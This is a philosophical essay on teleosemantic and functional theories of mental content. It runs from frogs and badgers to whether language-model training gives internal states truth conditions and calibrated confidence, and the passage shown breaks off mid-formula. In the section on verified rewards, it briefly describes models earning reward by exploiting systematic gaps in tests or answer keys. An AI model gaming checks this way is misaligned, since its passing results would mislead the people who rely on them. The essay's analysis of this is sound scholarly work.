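A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small and dark that moves past its eyes. Ruth Millikan, whose theory has done the most to draw attention to teleosemantics, holds that the state behind this movement means whatever it had to correspond to when, in the past, the frog's prey-catching system helped preserve systems of its kind. The system helped only when the frog got fed, so on her view the state means *frog food*. The state need not have corresponded to food reliably, as long as it did so often enough for the prey-catching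 system to benefit.

Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't settle whether a frog's visual system is for detecting flies or for detecting small dark things, because a healthy frog snaps at every small, dark, moving thing. Papineau replies that, on this theory, content depends on what makes the behaviour succeed, whatever triggers it, and a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt.

However, the same reasoning seems to allow that the state means *stomach filler*, or even *reproduction enhancer*, since a frog gains nothing by catching a fly that it fails to swallow, or by swallowing one that it fails to digest. Papineau once accepted that the content was indeterminate between these. He now answers with Karen Neander's idea that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect that the part is supposed to have. If the frog catches a fly and then can't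 swallow it, the fault lies with the swallowing mechanism. The specific function of the prey-catching system is therefore to catch flying insects, and the signal that guides this system represents a flying insect in a certain direction.

Neander drew the opposite conclusion about the frog. She agrees that frogs have the state because it helped their ancestors eat, but she thinks its content depends on what the visual system, which produces it, has the function of responding to. She argues that a healthy frog's visual system isn't malfunctioning when the frog snaps at a passing speck of mud, so the state must mean *small dark thing*, which is true of the mud. Papineau thinks this is a mistake, because a healthy system can still fail when its surroundings are unhelpful. Vision science supports Neander's position, though. According to mainstream theories of perception, the visual system represents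 an object's visible features before it represents anything hidden, such as whether the object is nutritious.

Dretske also emphasised the producer, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His test case was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters leads down to sediment nearly free of oxygen, where it can live. If someone uses a bar magnet to draw the bacterium upward, it dies. That looks like a natural mistake, but only if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free conditions. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state has a determinate content only in a creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, because no fixed list of nearer causes would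 then cover them all. Barry Loewer pointed out that every creature stops learning when it dies, so the nearer causes it can learn to use do form a fixed list.

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to challenge consumer-based theories of content. A mutation makes some kimu register red things and approach them. They climb the nearest hill at dawn to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. Selection favours the mutation for this reason alone. Millikan's and Papineau's theories imply that the kimu's inner state means *no snorf here* and that no kimu has ever represented red, even though a kimu will walk into a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag among them. Papineau sees nothing clearly wrong with this verdict if, as in Pietroski's story, the state does nothing except keep kimu out of danger. If the same state also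 guided them to apples and away from blood, he says, it might well represent red, because red would be the condition that served all those ends together.

Further facts about frogs or kimu seem unlikely to end the dispute, since the two sides use content to explain different things. Consumer-based content explains why acting on a state benefits the animal, and producer-based content explains how the animal identifies things.

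### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Evolution has had time to give owls brain states that represent voles, but not to give people brain states that represent traffic lights. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, answer that learning also selects brain states. In their example, a rat enters a new environment that contains red things, which it can eat, and blue things, which it can't. One neuron tends to fire at red things and another at blue things, and each has a synapse, or connection, onto a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat gets food when it approaches something red but not when it approaches something blue, so its brain keeps the first neuron's synapse and eliminates the second's. The surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding, because that effect explains why it survived.

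Its activity then represents something edible, because that is what must be present for the feeding to succeed. Neander would say it represents something red. Garson and Papineau don't try to settle this, because on either view the rat has acquired a new representation within its lifetime.

Justine Kingsbury objected that selection requires copying. If someone weighs two hypotheses and keeps one, that hypothesis has persisted but has not produced copies of itself. Garson and Papineau accept that synapses don't reproduce either, but reply that the demand for copies is arbitrary. They require only that one member of a population lasted longer than another because of something it did. Whether training a neural network is a process of this kind is a further question. Another is how to treat an exact duplicate of the rat that came together by accident. It would have no such history, so on these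 theories its states would have no content.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps the link with past success but adds a requirement about how the state relates to the world. His theory rests on *task functions*. In Frances Egan's summary, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and either some process has stabilised it or someone designed the system to produce it. The stabilising process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own persistence. An internal state represents something when it stands in an exploitable relation, such as a correlation, to features of the environment that matter to the task, and the system's processing of that state is crucial to performing the task. Shea thinks these ingredients occur together in nature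 because stabilising processes favour robust outcomes, and relying on exploitable relations is a good way to achieve them.

The relation helps to choose between candidate contents. Shea describes a rat with a *place cell*, a neuron that fires at a particular location L. The rat once set off from L in a certain direction, found food, and became more likely to do the same again. The cell's firing correlates with being at L, but also with being at a spot with a little black dot on the floor, and with a certain arrangement of visible features. The content should be the condition that most directly explains why setting off in that direction led to food. That condition is being at L, because the food lies in that direction from L and would still be there if somebody wiped away the dot.

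Shea's clause about design would give task functions to many AI systems. For example, a company that builds a program to withhold doubtful answers has designed it to produce that outcome. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, a theory meant to explain where content originally comes from can't rely on functions that depend on intentions, because intentions already have content. A confidence signal whose function came only from its designers would have content derived from their intentions, much as a percentage sign does.

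### Signals that come in degrees

The eagle call is either given or not. If it is right one time in ten, it still means *eagle*, not "there is a 10% chance of an eagle." So a state doesn't represent a frequency just because it has a success rate. The case is different when the consumer's response varies by degree.

Imagine a badger that sniffs patches of soil. For each patch, its brain produces a signal between 0 and 1, and the badger digs with an effort, e, equal to the signal. If there is a grub, the dig brings in e units of food. It costs e²/2 units whether there is a grub or not. Over many patches, of which a fraction f hold grubs, the badger's average gain is

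f × e − e²/2 = f²/2 − (e − f)²/2.

A badger gains the most when its effort e equals the frequency f. With a reading of 0.8, it gains 0.32 on average if 80% of the patches have grubs, but loses 0.08 on average if only 30% do.

The best effort is 1 in a patch with a grub and 0 in a patch without one, so no fact about a single patch explains why an effort of 0.8 was a good response. That effort suits only a run of patches in which 80% hold grubs. If we follow Papineau's recipe and identify the condition this behaviour is appropriate to, we get a frequency. The reading of 0.8 then represents that grubs turn up in 80% of such patches, and it is correct if they do. This makes calibration part of the content rather than a test that an observer applies. The loss from a mismatch between effort e and frequency f is (e − f)²/2, which is half the squared gap that Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score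 counts as reliability.

History also helps to choose the reference class, which consists of the past digs at a reading of 0.8 that helped to preserve the badger's system. Grubs may have been more common in wet soil than in dry, but if badgers dug equally hard in both, selection acted on the combined results. It is unclear how far back to look. Some theorists count only recent selection, so on their view a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight.

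This result depends on a consumer that uses the whole scale. Suppose an app shows a chatbot's answers when a signal reads at least 0.8 and hides them otherwise. The app treats 0.81 and 0.99 alike, so its success can't depend on the difference between them. At most, the signal represents that answers of this kind are right often enough to show. The result also depends on letting the consumer's use of the signal determine its content. Neander's approach might take the badger's signal to represent a smell of a certain strength, in which case the signal could be accurate however often grubs are present. Under Dretske's strict notion of indication, which requires a probability of one, a reading of 0.8 wouldn't indicate a grub.

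### Always 0.9, with a frequency of 0.7

Suppose that 70% of the patches where the badger's signal reads 0.9 contain grubs. Is the signal overconfident, or does a reading of 0.9 mean a 70% chance of grubs?

If the badger responds to a reading of 0.9 with an effort of 0.7, the signal means 70%. The "0.9" is then only the label on a researcher's instrument, and the badger already corrects for the difference when it uses the signal. (A chatbot's "90% sure" can't be reinterpreted as 70%, because English speakers have settled what it means.) If instead grubs used to turn up in 90% of these patches, and the badger still digs with an effort of 0.9, the signal misrepresents the new conditions.

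The hard case is a badger that digs with an effort of 0.9, as its ancestors always did, although the frequency of grubs was always 0.7. Its average gain is 0.225, close to the possible 0.245, so selection might never remove the habit. The digging turned up grubs in 70% of the patches, which suggests that the reading means 70%. But it would have brought a net gain at any frequency above 45%, so if we ask with Millikan what the success required, the reading means only *more than 45%*. This is a numerical version of the frog's indeterminacy. To call the signal overconfident, we would need it to mean 90%, the frequency that such an effort would suit best. That content is the hardest of the three to get from the history, because selection can't favour a thing for doing what nothing of its kind has ever done, and no reading of 0.9 ever went with a frequency of 90%.

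Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, regards this kind of result as a serious fault in the theory. A state *reliably misrepresents* a property if it represents that property, always attributes it falsely, and does so reliably in the same circumstances. Her standard example supposes that nothing is really coloured. Our experiences of red would then always be false, although ripe tomatoes would dependably cause them. A case is *clean* if the misrepresentation is also useful, stable across generations and produced by a robust causal connection. Teleosemantics allows unclean cases, such as the badger whose environment has changed. But if that badger's descendants go on digging successfully at the new frequency, selection gives the signal a new content, and the misrepresentation disappears without any correction to the signal.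 Mendelovici's underlying objection is that, under the theory, a state can be false only if something else has also gone wrong.

Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that the theory can accommodate most cases and that the rest are no objection to it. It can accommodate the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller than an equal one because larger circles surround it. The illusion is systematic, but it is a by-product of a mechanism that evolution kept because it usually gets sizes right. The theory rules out the remaining, clean cases, because if a state represents whatever explains its selection, nothing can explain its selection without being what it represents. Artiga sees this as a restatement of the theory. Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly from the theory.

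One of her reasons is that if a state that succeeds in the normal way can't be false, we could infer that colours exist just by noting that we represent them and that doing so is useful. Similarly, we could infer from the usefulness of the badger's signal that it is calibrated, without counting any grubs. Artiga replies that the inference is harmless, since a property that explains why a state was selected must have existed. Mendelovici compares this to defending a theory on which people imagine only what is true. Its defenders could recast "if I imagine it, it is so" as "if it is so, it is so", but that wouldn't make the original claim any more credible. Her argument is persuasive largely because it uses colour, where we seem to know what our experiences represent before we know anything about their history. Nobody has that kind of access to a badger's signal. On a teleosemantic account,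 we would have to count the grubs to find out what the reading means, so we couldn't establish calibration from usefulness alone.

Her other reason is harder to dismiss. Our sense of heaviness helps us tell objects apart, but it misleads us into expecting that objects that are hard to lift here will be hard to lift on the moon. A plausible explanation is that we represent heaviness as a property of the object itself, when we are tracking a relation between the object and its surroundings. The badger might make similar mistakes. Suppose that some digs succeed only if three independent conditions hold, that each condition's signal reads 0.9 while the condition holds with a frequency of 0.7, and that the badger multiplies the readings. It digs with an effort of 0.73 when all three conditions hold with a frequency of only 0.34, and it loses about 0.016 per dig. We can explain the loss by three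 false premises if each signal means 90%, but if each means 70%, we have to say that the badger started from correct figures and combined them badly, even though multiplication is the right way to combine them.

Papineau's treatment of the kimu suggests how a teleosemanticist could agree with her here. If the multiplying mechanism was selected because it worked on calibrated signals elsewhere in the badger's brain, it is a consumer that needs 0.9 to mean 90%, and the content has to suit all the consumers together. The signal's other readings also matter. Mendelovici mentions the dances honeybees use to direct one another to nectar. If by chance there is never any nectar in one direction, a dance for that direction is always false, but it still gets its meaning from the rule that governs all the dances. In the same way, the badger's 0.9 can be permanently too high if its readings of 0.2, 0.5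 and 0.7 all match their frequencies. So a consumer-based theory can allow for lasting overconfidence in a signal that belongs to a working scale or feeds several processes, but not in one with a single reading and a single use.

Some signals may also persist because they are too high. Papineau considers the claim that most healthy people overrate their own social standing, and supposes that the error evolved because it keeps them enterprising. He says that such a belief serves both to keep people enterprising and to guide their actions towards what they want. Only the second function determines the belief's content, and the belief needs to be true to perform it. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money because she overrates her standing will not win the money. A confidence signal could likewise stay inflated because it encourages persistence, and still be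 false.

### Whether functions yield truth conditions

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin doubt that anything in the badger or the frog is true or false. As *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) reconstructs their objection, they accept that selection can give an inner state the function of guiding an animal's responses to flies, and that the state can fail at this. They deny that it therefore represents things as being a certain way. Smoke correlates with fire without being true or false, and on their view a state with the function of correlating with flies is still only a correlate, one that may fail. They add that content in the full sense presents its object in a particular way, as *fly* rather than *small dark thing*, and that selection is insensitive to such differences. They argue that truth and falsity come only with social practices of making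 claims.

Mann and Pain concede that correlation plus function isn't content, and that Dretske's and Neander's theories may be open to this objection. But they argue that Millikan's theory also includes a mapping, a rule for which state of the world each signal is supposed to correspond to. In her account, a producer and a consumer that evolved together define this mapping. Because the mapping applies to each individual signal, while correlation is a statistical fact about many cases, a signal can be correct by accident. If the frog's visual system misfires just as a fly passes, the signal is true, even though the fly didn't cause it. When the dark spot is a shadow, the signal is false, and its falsity explains why the frog goes hungry. Mann and Pain also deny that a theory of content has to supply ways of presenting an object, since Millikan explains by other means how two thoughts about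 the same thing can differ.

They also suspect that the remaining disagreement is about words. Hutto and Myin accept the same mechanism in the frog, and a standard that the frog's state can fail to meet, but withhold only the term "truth". That seems fair for the frog. "True" is an awkward word for the badger anyway, since the badger never needed an exact match and its gain falls off gradually as the frequency departs from the reading. Its history supports a standard of accuracy that comes in degrees.

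John Haugeland had a more specific reason for thinking that functions fall short. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Because of a limitation in their visual system, the birds also avoid butterflies with a rare pattern of red and green stripes, which are generally edible. Haugeland denied that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. He argued that a single bird can malfunction by comparison with its species, but that biology gives us no grounds for saying the whole species is wrong. A consumer-based theory has a partial answer, because avoidance is appropriate to poison, whatever its colour. If the birds' state means *poisonous*, every one of them is wrong about every edible striped butterfly, just as the monkeys are wrong about clouds.

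Haugeland thought the missing element was a commitment to objects on which different tests should agree. Someone who cares whether a butterfly is yellow can look at it, measure it with a colorimeter or analyse its cells, and will treat conflicting results as a sign that something is wrong. Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment might itself consist of functions, some of them acquired through learning or culture, and that Haugeland never shows otherwise. The badger has no such commitment. It digs when it smells grubs and does not track how often it was right.

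## What training selects for: text, approval or truth

The badger inherited its signal from animals that dug for grubs and ate them, whereas a language model gets its weights from training. Teleosemantics can attribute content to the model's signals only if training can give them functions, as natural selection did for the badger's signal. Training might qualify, since most defenders take functions to come from natural selection or some similar process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whether it does depends largely on how similar training is to natural selection.

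### Whether gradient descent is selection

Pre-training uses gradient descent. For every weight, the algorithm calculates how a slight increase would change the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. There is only one set of weights at any time, so there are no rival networks to compete, leave copies or be discarded.

*Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as useful traits do. The one crucial difference it identifies is that mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. But it argues that this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

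There is also a mathematical resemblance. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that a standard equation for evolution, published by Russell Lande in the 1970s, has the form of a gradient method:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the population's average for a set of traits, W̄ is its average fitness, and G describes the heritable variation. Gradient descent changes the weights w by Δw = −η∇L, where L is the loss and η is the step size. The paper also reports a proof that one class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to a common version of gradient descent in the limit.

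However, following an equation is not enough to give something a function. A marble sliding through thick syrup to the bottom of a bowl follows an equation of the same form, with height in place of loss, but its position has no function. Unlike the marble's movement, each training step depends on how well the network has just predicted a passage. Training is therefore a form of learning from feedback, which Shea counts among the processes that can give a system functions.

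We can also say what it means for training to keep an internal state because of its effect. The state itself, a pattern of activations, is gone once the network has processed the text. What lasts is the weights that produce it. If w is one of these weights and a is the activation it affects, the change to w depends on

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂w.

The factor ∂L/∂a measures how much the loss depends on the activation a. If no later part of the network uses a, this factor is zero, so the gradient through a does not change w. A probe might still find that a differs between true and false statements. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) borrows a comparison from Shea. The neurons in a brain might differ slightly in colour, and the colours might happen to correlate with something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds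 to them.

Mechanisms inside a single network can also compete. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which a network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). The network first memorised the training examples, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had found a general method, and the memorising components then disappeared. Both mechanisms fitted the training examples, so accuracy on those examples can't explain why the memorising one disappeared. Training of this kind usually penalises large weights, and the general method can work with smaller ones. The case resembles that of the rat whose brain kept one synapse and eliminated another, which Garson and Papineau accept as selection without copying.

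Later stages of training come closer still to trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a question, partly at random, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, leaves open whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, but suggests that learning alone may be enough. That seems right for theories like Shea's. Anyone who thinks functions require reproduction with inheritance has to deny them to both the model and the rat's synapse.

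### What pre-training rewards

Suppose that a fraction q of the relevant training passages continue with "Sydney" and that the model gives that word a probability p. Under the usual loss, −ln p for the word that actually comes next, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of "Sydney" is p − 1 when the passage says "Sydney" and p when it doesn't. Averaged over the passages, this is

q(p − 1) + (1 − q)p = p − q.

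Training raises a word's logit while p, the model's probability for that word, is below q, the word's frequency in the training text, and lowers it while p is above q. If the word is "Sydney" in four passages out of five, the pressure stops when p reaches 0.80. In real models the match is seldom exact, because the same weights serve many passages at once. Every value of p matters, as every level of effort does for the badger that adjusts its digging to the frequency of grubs. The training history therefore supports a graded standard of accuracy for p, but one measured against how often a word appears in text.

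*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* makes the same point with an invented case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears the news. A model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model fails if its task is to name capitals, but it succeeds if its task is to predict text, because most people would still write "Warsaw". According to the paper, which task a model has depends on what caused training to strengthen its dispositions. Pre-training strengthened them according to how probable words were given the words before them, so it would not have corrected a probable but false continuation.

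Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue on similar grounds, in *Are Language Models Rational?*, that none of a pre-trained model's internal states is a belief. They grant, for the sake of argument, that these states represent the world. Their first premise is that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, which isn't true of every representation. Someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that they are, but does make one by believing it, even if the belief gives them confidence in the kitchen. The second premise is that a model's internal states are correct or defective according to how they contribute to what the model is supposed to do. A pre-trained model is supposed to capture the probabilities of words in its training text, so its internal states are correct if they help with that and defective if they don't. Being false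 therefore isn't enough to make one of these states defective, as it would be if the state were a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that even if the best way to predict text is to build a model of the world the text describes, the purpose of that model is still to predict the data. The model may be true, and its truth may well help with prediction, but a false, simpler model that predicted the text better would fully serve the same purpose.

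On this argument, the states of a pre-trained model can have false content, as an imagining can, but the falsehood is not a fault. A teleosemanticist may not be able to accept so easily that the states have such content, because on that theory the history that sets the standard for a state also fixes what it represents. If a state was selected only for matching text, it may not be about cities at all.

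Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* reaches a conclusion of this kind for a simple system. Umeå University's announcement of a talk on the project identifies the system as Word2Vec, a 2013 method that turns each word into a list of numbers by training on which words occur near each other. Differences between these lists often match differences in meaning. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is similar to the step from "king" to "queen". Mallory applies a consumer-based theory and concludes that the lists describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. He classes them as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for signals that describe and direct at once, as a bee's dance both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. On this analysis, the list for "Canberra" can be wrong about the contexts in which the word appears. Word2Vec has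 none of the components that later language models added, so the result doesn't automatically extend to what happens deep inside a large network.

### Three ways to add truth

Hofweber and colleagues think other kinds of training can make truth a standard. The most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the original model to give answers the second network predicts people will prefer. People may judge the answers by how concise, helpful, elegant or truthful they are. If training keeps internal states because they contribute to truthful answers, then truth becomes part of what those states are supposed to achieve. Hofweber and colleagues also use this argument to apply norms of coherence to some fine-tuned models.

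Mollo and Millière also defend this account of content. They distinguish a language model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. Feedback that rewards truthful answers gives the model the ultimate function of stating facts, so a false answer is a misrepresentation. The answers don't have to be accurate very often for this to hold, and neither do the monkeys' eagle calls.

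They also answer the complaint that text alone can't connect a model to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others, who may have learned about it the same way. A model's training text puts it at the end of a similar chain of testimony, which connects its internal states to uranium. Feedback for truthfulness supplies the standard by which those states can be wrong about it.

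*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that fine-tuning still trains a model to predict tokens, even when people decide which completion is correct. The paper argues that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they concern statistical correlations between tokens. The model does output only tokens, but a teleosemanticist needs to know why training kept a disposition, and a description of the output doesn't settle that. A vervet monkey's call, for example, is about eagles even though the monkey produces only sounds.

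Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model connected to a camera could have states that respond to what is there, provided that its perception has the function of being accurate. Mollo and Millière deny that adding images is enough. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. They see nothing in this training that would give CLIP a function involving the world. They make the same point about SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps. The robot moves real objects, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. A camera would therefore help only if training favoured states because they matched what was in front of it.

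The last route is to pre-train the model on text chosen because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues say that text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough, because only deliberate choice would make truth part of the states' purpose. Suppose two developers train identical networks on identical text in the same order, but one picked every document for its truth and the other got the same collection by luck. The two networks end with the same weights, yet on their view only the first has truth as a standard. A historical theory can accept this difference, since truth explains why the first developer's text was there. But that explanation depends on the developer's intentions, which makes the standard a derived one, like the standard for percentage signs.

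### Raters who share the mistake

Hofweber and colleagues worry that, in their own main example, the model's states may be tied to human raters' beliefs rather than to the facts, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. They leave the question open, noting that philosophers raise similar doubts about whether human perception connects us to the world or only to how it appears.

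The Sydney case shows how serious the worry is. Suppose that the model chooses between "Sydney" and "Canberra", that p is its probability for "Sydney", and that R(S) and R(C) are the average rewards for the two answers. The effect of a small rise in the logit of "Sydney" on the expected reward is

p(1 − p) × (R(S) − R(C)).

The formula includes what the raters approve, but not which city is the capital. If six raters in ten think it is Sydney and each approves only the answer they believe, the average rewards are 0.6 for "Sydney" and 0.4 for the other answer. At p = 0.80, the result is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, so training makes "Sydney" more likely still. If the raters check an atlas, the rewards are 0 and 1 and the result is −0.16, so training makes "Sydney" less likely.

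*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a philosophical paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, takes this side. It argues that current models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It concludes that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these representations towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgments of outputs. The paper argues that this limitation isn't fatal, because a system can understand things about the world without representations directed at it. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) objects to Mollo and Millière on related grounds. He argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from cases of animals selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas language models are selected for adequate language and derive their connection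 to the world from human raters.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* holds that fine-tuning selects against false answers because they are false, rather than because raters believe they are, and that raters are the means by which falsity affects training. That is plausible where raters check sources or know the subject, because their individual mistakes then differ and the facts explain what their approvals have in common. Across millions of ratings, a mechanism that finds the true answer will do better than one that anticipates a particular person's errors. Dretske similarly suggested that a state in an animal can represent a distant thing when no fixed list of nearer causes could replace it.

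However, most raters share some mistakes. When they all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a mechanism that predicts their opinion scores better in training than one that finds the truth. The content that the training history supports therefore depends on how often such cases arose and whether the model learned to exploit them. If the model mostly learned to find true answers, the raters' mistake was a flaw in its training and "Sydney" is false by the model's own standard, but if it learned to say what people like its raters would accept, "Sydney" is a success.

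A schoolchild also learns capital cities from a teacher's approval, and we don't conclude that the child's beliefs are about the teacher. Unlike the model in this example, which was trained on approval alone, the child has other uses for those beliefs, such as catching the right plane, and a brain that evolved to get such things right.

### Truth as a means

Training may select for truth earlier, without any raters. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) replies to sceptics who infer that a model knows nothing because it fundamentally only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't infer how a model achieves its training objective from the objective itself. Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helped genes spread. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* gives the example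 of a physics textbook, whose words a model could predict more easily if it had worked out some physics.

Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this, since they agree that a true world model would probably help, but they deny that helping makes truth the standard. Hearts are a problem for this view because pumping is only a means to reproduction, yet a heart that stops pumping is defective even in an animal that will never breed again. Neander explains this with the rule that a part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. By the same rule, if training kept a mechanism because it registered which city was the capital, and later parts of the network used the result to predict text about embassies, elections and flights, then the mechanism's function is to register capitals. It fails when it registers the wrong city, even if the network still predicts the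 next word correctly.

By contrast, training would keep the false but simpler world model that Hofweber and colleagues describe because it was simple, so its falsehood would not be a defect. Whether truth is the standard for a state depends on whether the state was useful because it was true. Herrmann and Levinstein blur this distinction a little when they say that models may track the truth as a "means" and that humans do so as a "byproduct". A byproduct doesn't set a standard, which is why a heart that pumps without thumping isn't defective.

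Truth may not have been what helped during training. A mechanism that registers the city writers treat as the capital predicts text as well as one that registers the actual capital, and better where writers are wrong. The frog had to catch real food to benefit, whereas the model only had to match what people wrote. A consumer-based theory therefore seems to favour the view that even states deep inside the network are about text.

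The best reply is that different writers make different mistakes, so to predict atlases, careless posts and jokes alike, it may be efficient for a model to store the fact once and adjust it for each writer. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes a hypothetical model that imitates someone with a poor grasp of geography by starting from the actual capital and then changing the answer to a wrong one. The stored state would then have its own standard, which is whether it matches the fact. The model could correctly represent Canberra as Australia's capital and still correctly give "Sydney" a probability of 0.80 when predicting a careless post.

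Mollo and Millière tentatively allow something like this for games. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal record of the board, and editing that record changed which moves the network predicted. Mollo and Millière suggest that the network thereby gained the function of predicting legal moves. Othello is an unusually favourable case because the lists contain only legal moves, so a mechanism that follows the text never conflicts with one that follows the board. Such conflicts can arise with text from the internet, which includes many false statements about Australia.

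*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes a test for cases where word statistics and facts conflict. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos", than with the name of the country's capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to fit the word statistics. If the first change improved performance more, that would be evidence that the model relies on the facts. Performance would mean predicting likely text for a pre-trained model, and giving true answers for a model tuned to be truthful.

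No one has yet run the test that would separate the two contents, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 comes close. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two pre-trained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and then pushed the activations away from the values that matched a city's real position. The models became much worse at saying which country the city was in. Pushing the activations towards the right values helped only slightly. The models therefore used something related to location. But as the paper that proposes the test points out, the researchers scored the answers against the facts, although these models had learned to predict text, and they didn't compare the effect with that of changing the fit to word statistics.

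### Verdicts on "Sydney"

On most of these views, the pre-trained model's 0.80 itself should be judged as a prediction of text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also implies that the states behind the number represent only word statistics. Herrmann and Levinstein's argument leaves it possible that some other state, perhaps the one the probe reads, is supposed to track which city is the capital.

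The disagreement is sharper when a model has been fine-tuned by raters who mostly believe the answer is "Sydney". On Mollo and Millière's view, the model was trained to be truthful and has failed. The ICML paper's conclusion implies that the model's states represent what people believe, in which case those states are correct. Hofweber and colleagues would side with Mollo and Millière if feedback connects the model to the truth, but they are unsure whether it does.

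The tuned model's 0.80 still doesn't mean that the answer has an 80% chance of being true. In the reward formula, the pressure on "Sydney" has the same sign for every p between 0 and 1, so p doesn't settle at a frequency the way it did in pre-training. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model, which may halt the change partway. The resulting number is then a compromise between word frequencies and rewards, and it is hard to say what frequency, if any, it should match.

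### Rewards for verified answers

Many developers now also use rewards that don't depend on a rater's opinion. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, or runs code the model has written against a set of tests. If the model answers 408 when asked for 17 × 24, and a program checks this by doing the multiplication, training strengthens the disposition that produced the answer because the answer is correct. Nobody's belief about the product affects the reward, so the conclusion that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs doesn't apply to this part of training.

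Training against stored solutions or tests can still select for passing the check rather than for truth. A stored solution can contain a typing error, and a set of tests can accept a program that works only on the tested cases. Scattered errors in the solutions matter little, since no general method could anticipate them, and a mechanism that really multiplies will earn the most reward. Systematic gaps are more serious. If the model repeatedly earned rewards by exploiting them, passing the check explains its dispositions better than being right does. The same is true of training with raters, but a good checker has fewer shared mistakes to exploit.

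Such rewards also cover only some subjects. A developer could include questions about capitals with "Canberra" in the answer key, and "Sydney" would then be wrong by the standard used in training. Without such questions, we would have to argue that a model rewarded for correct sums and working code acquired the general function of answering correctly, not just the function of solving those kinds of problems. The training history might not determine which function it acquired.

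Rewarding verified answers does not directly reward calibrated confidence. Suppose a model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the correct answer with probability p, its average reward is p, which is highest when it always gives that answer. The reward does not depend on whether answers given with probability 0.80 are right 80% of the time. Unless developers add a separate reward for calibrated confidence, this training can make truth a standard for the answer without making calibration a standard for the probability attached to it.

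## Functional accounts: content from what a state does now

Once training ends, a language model's weights stop changing, and its responses depend on those weights and the input. Two networks with the same weights behave alike, regardless of how they were trained. This makes it natural to look for a state's content in what the state does now, rather than in what past selection kept it for. On a *functional account*, in the sense used here, a state's content depends on its present causal role or structure, whatever its history.

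### Representing and looking up

Anyone who defends a functional account must first show that the system represents something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models sometimes do, and gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state R to represent a feature z. None of them refers to the past: (1) R carries information about z; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in circumstances; and (4) R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

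The information in question is mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

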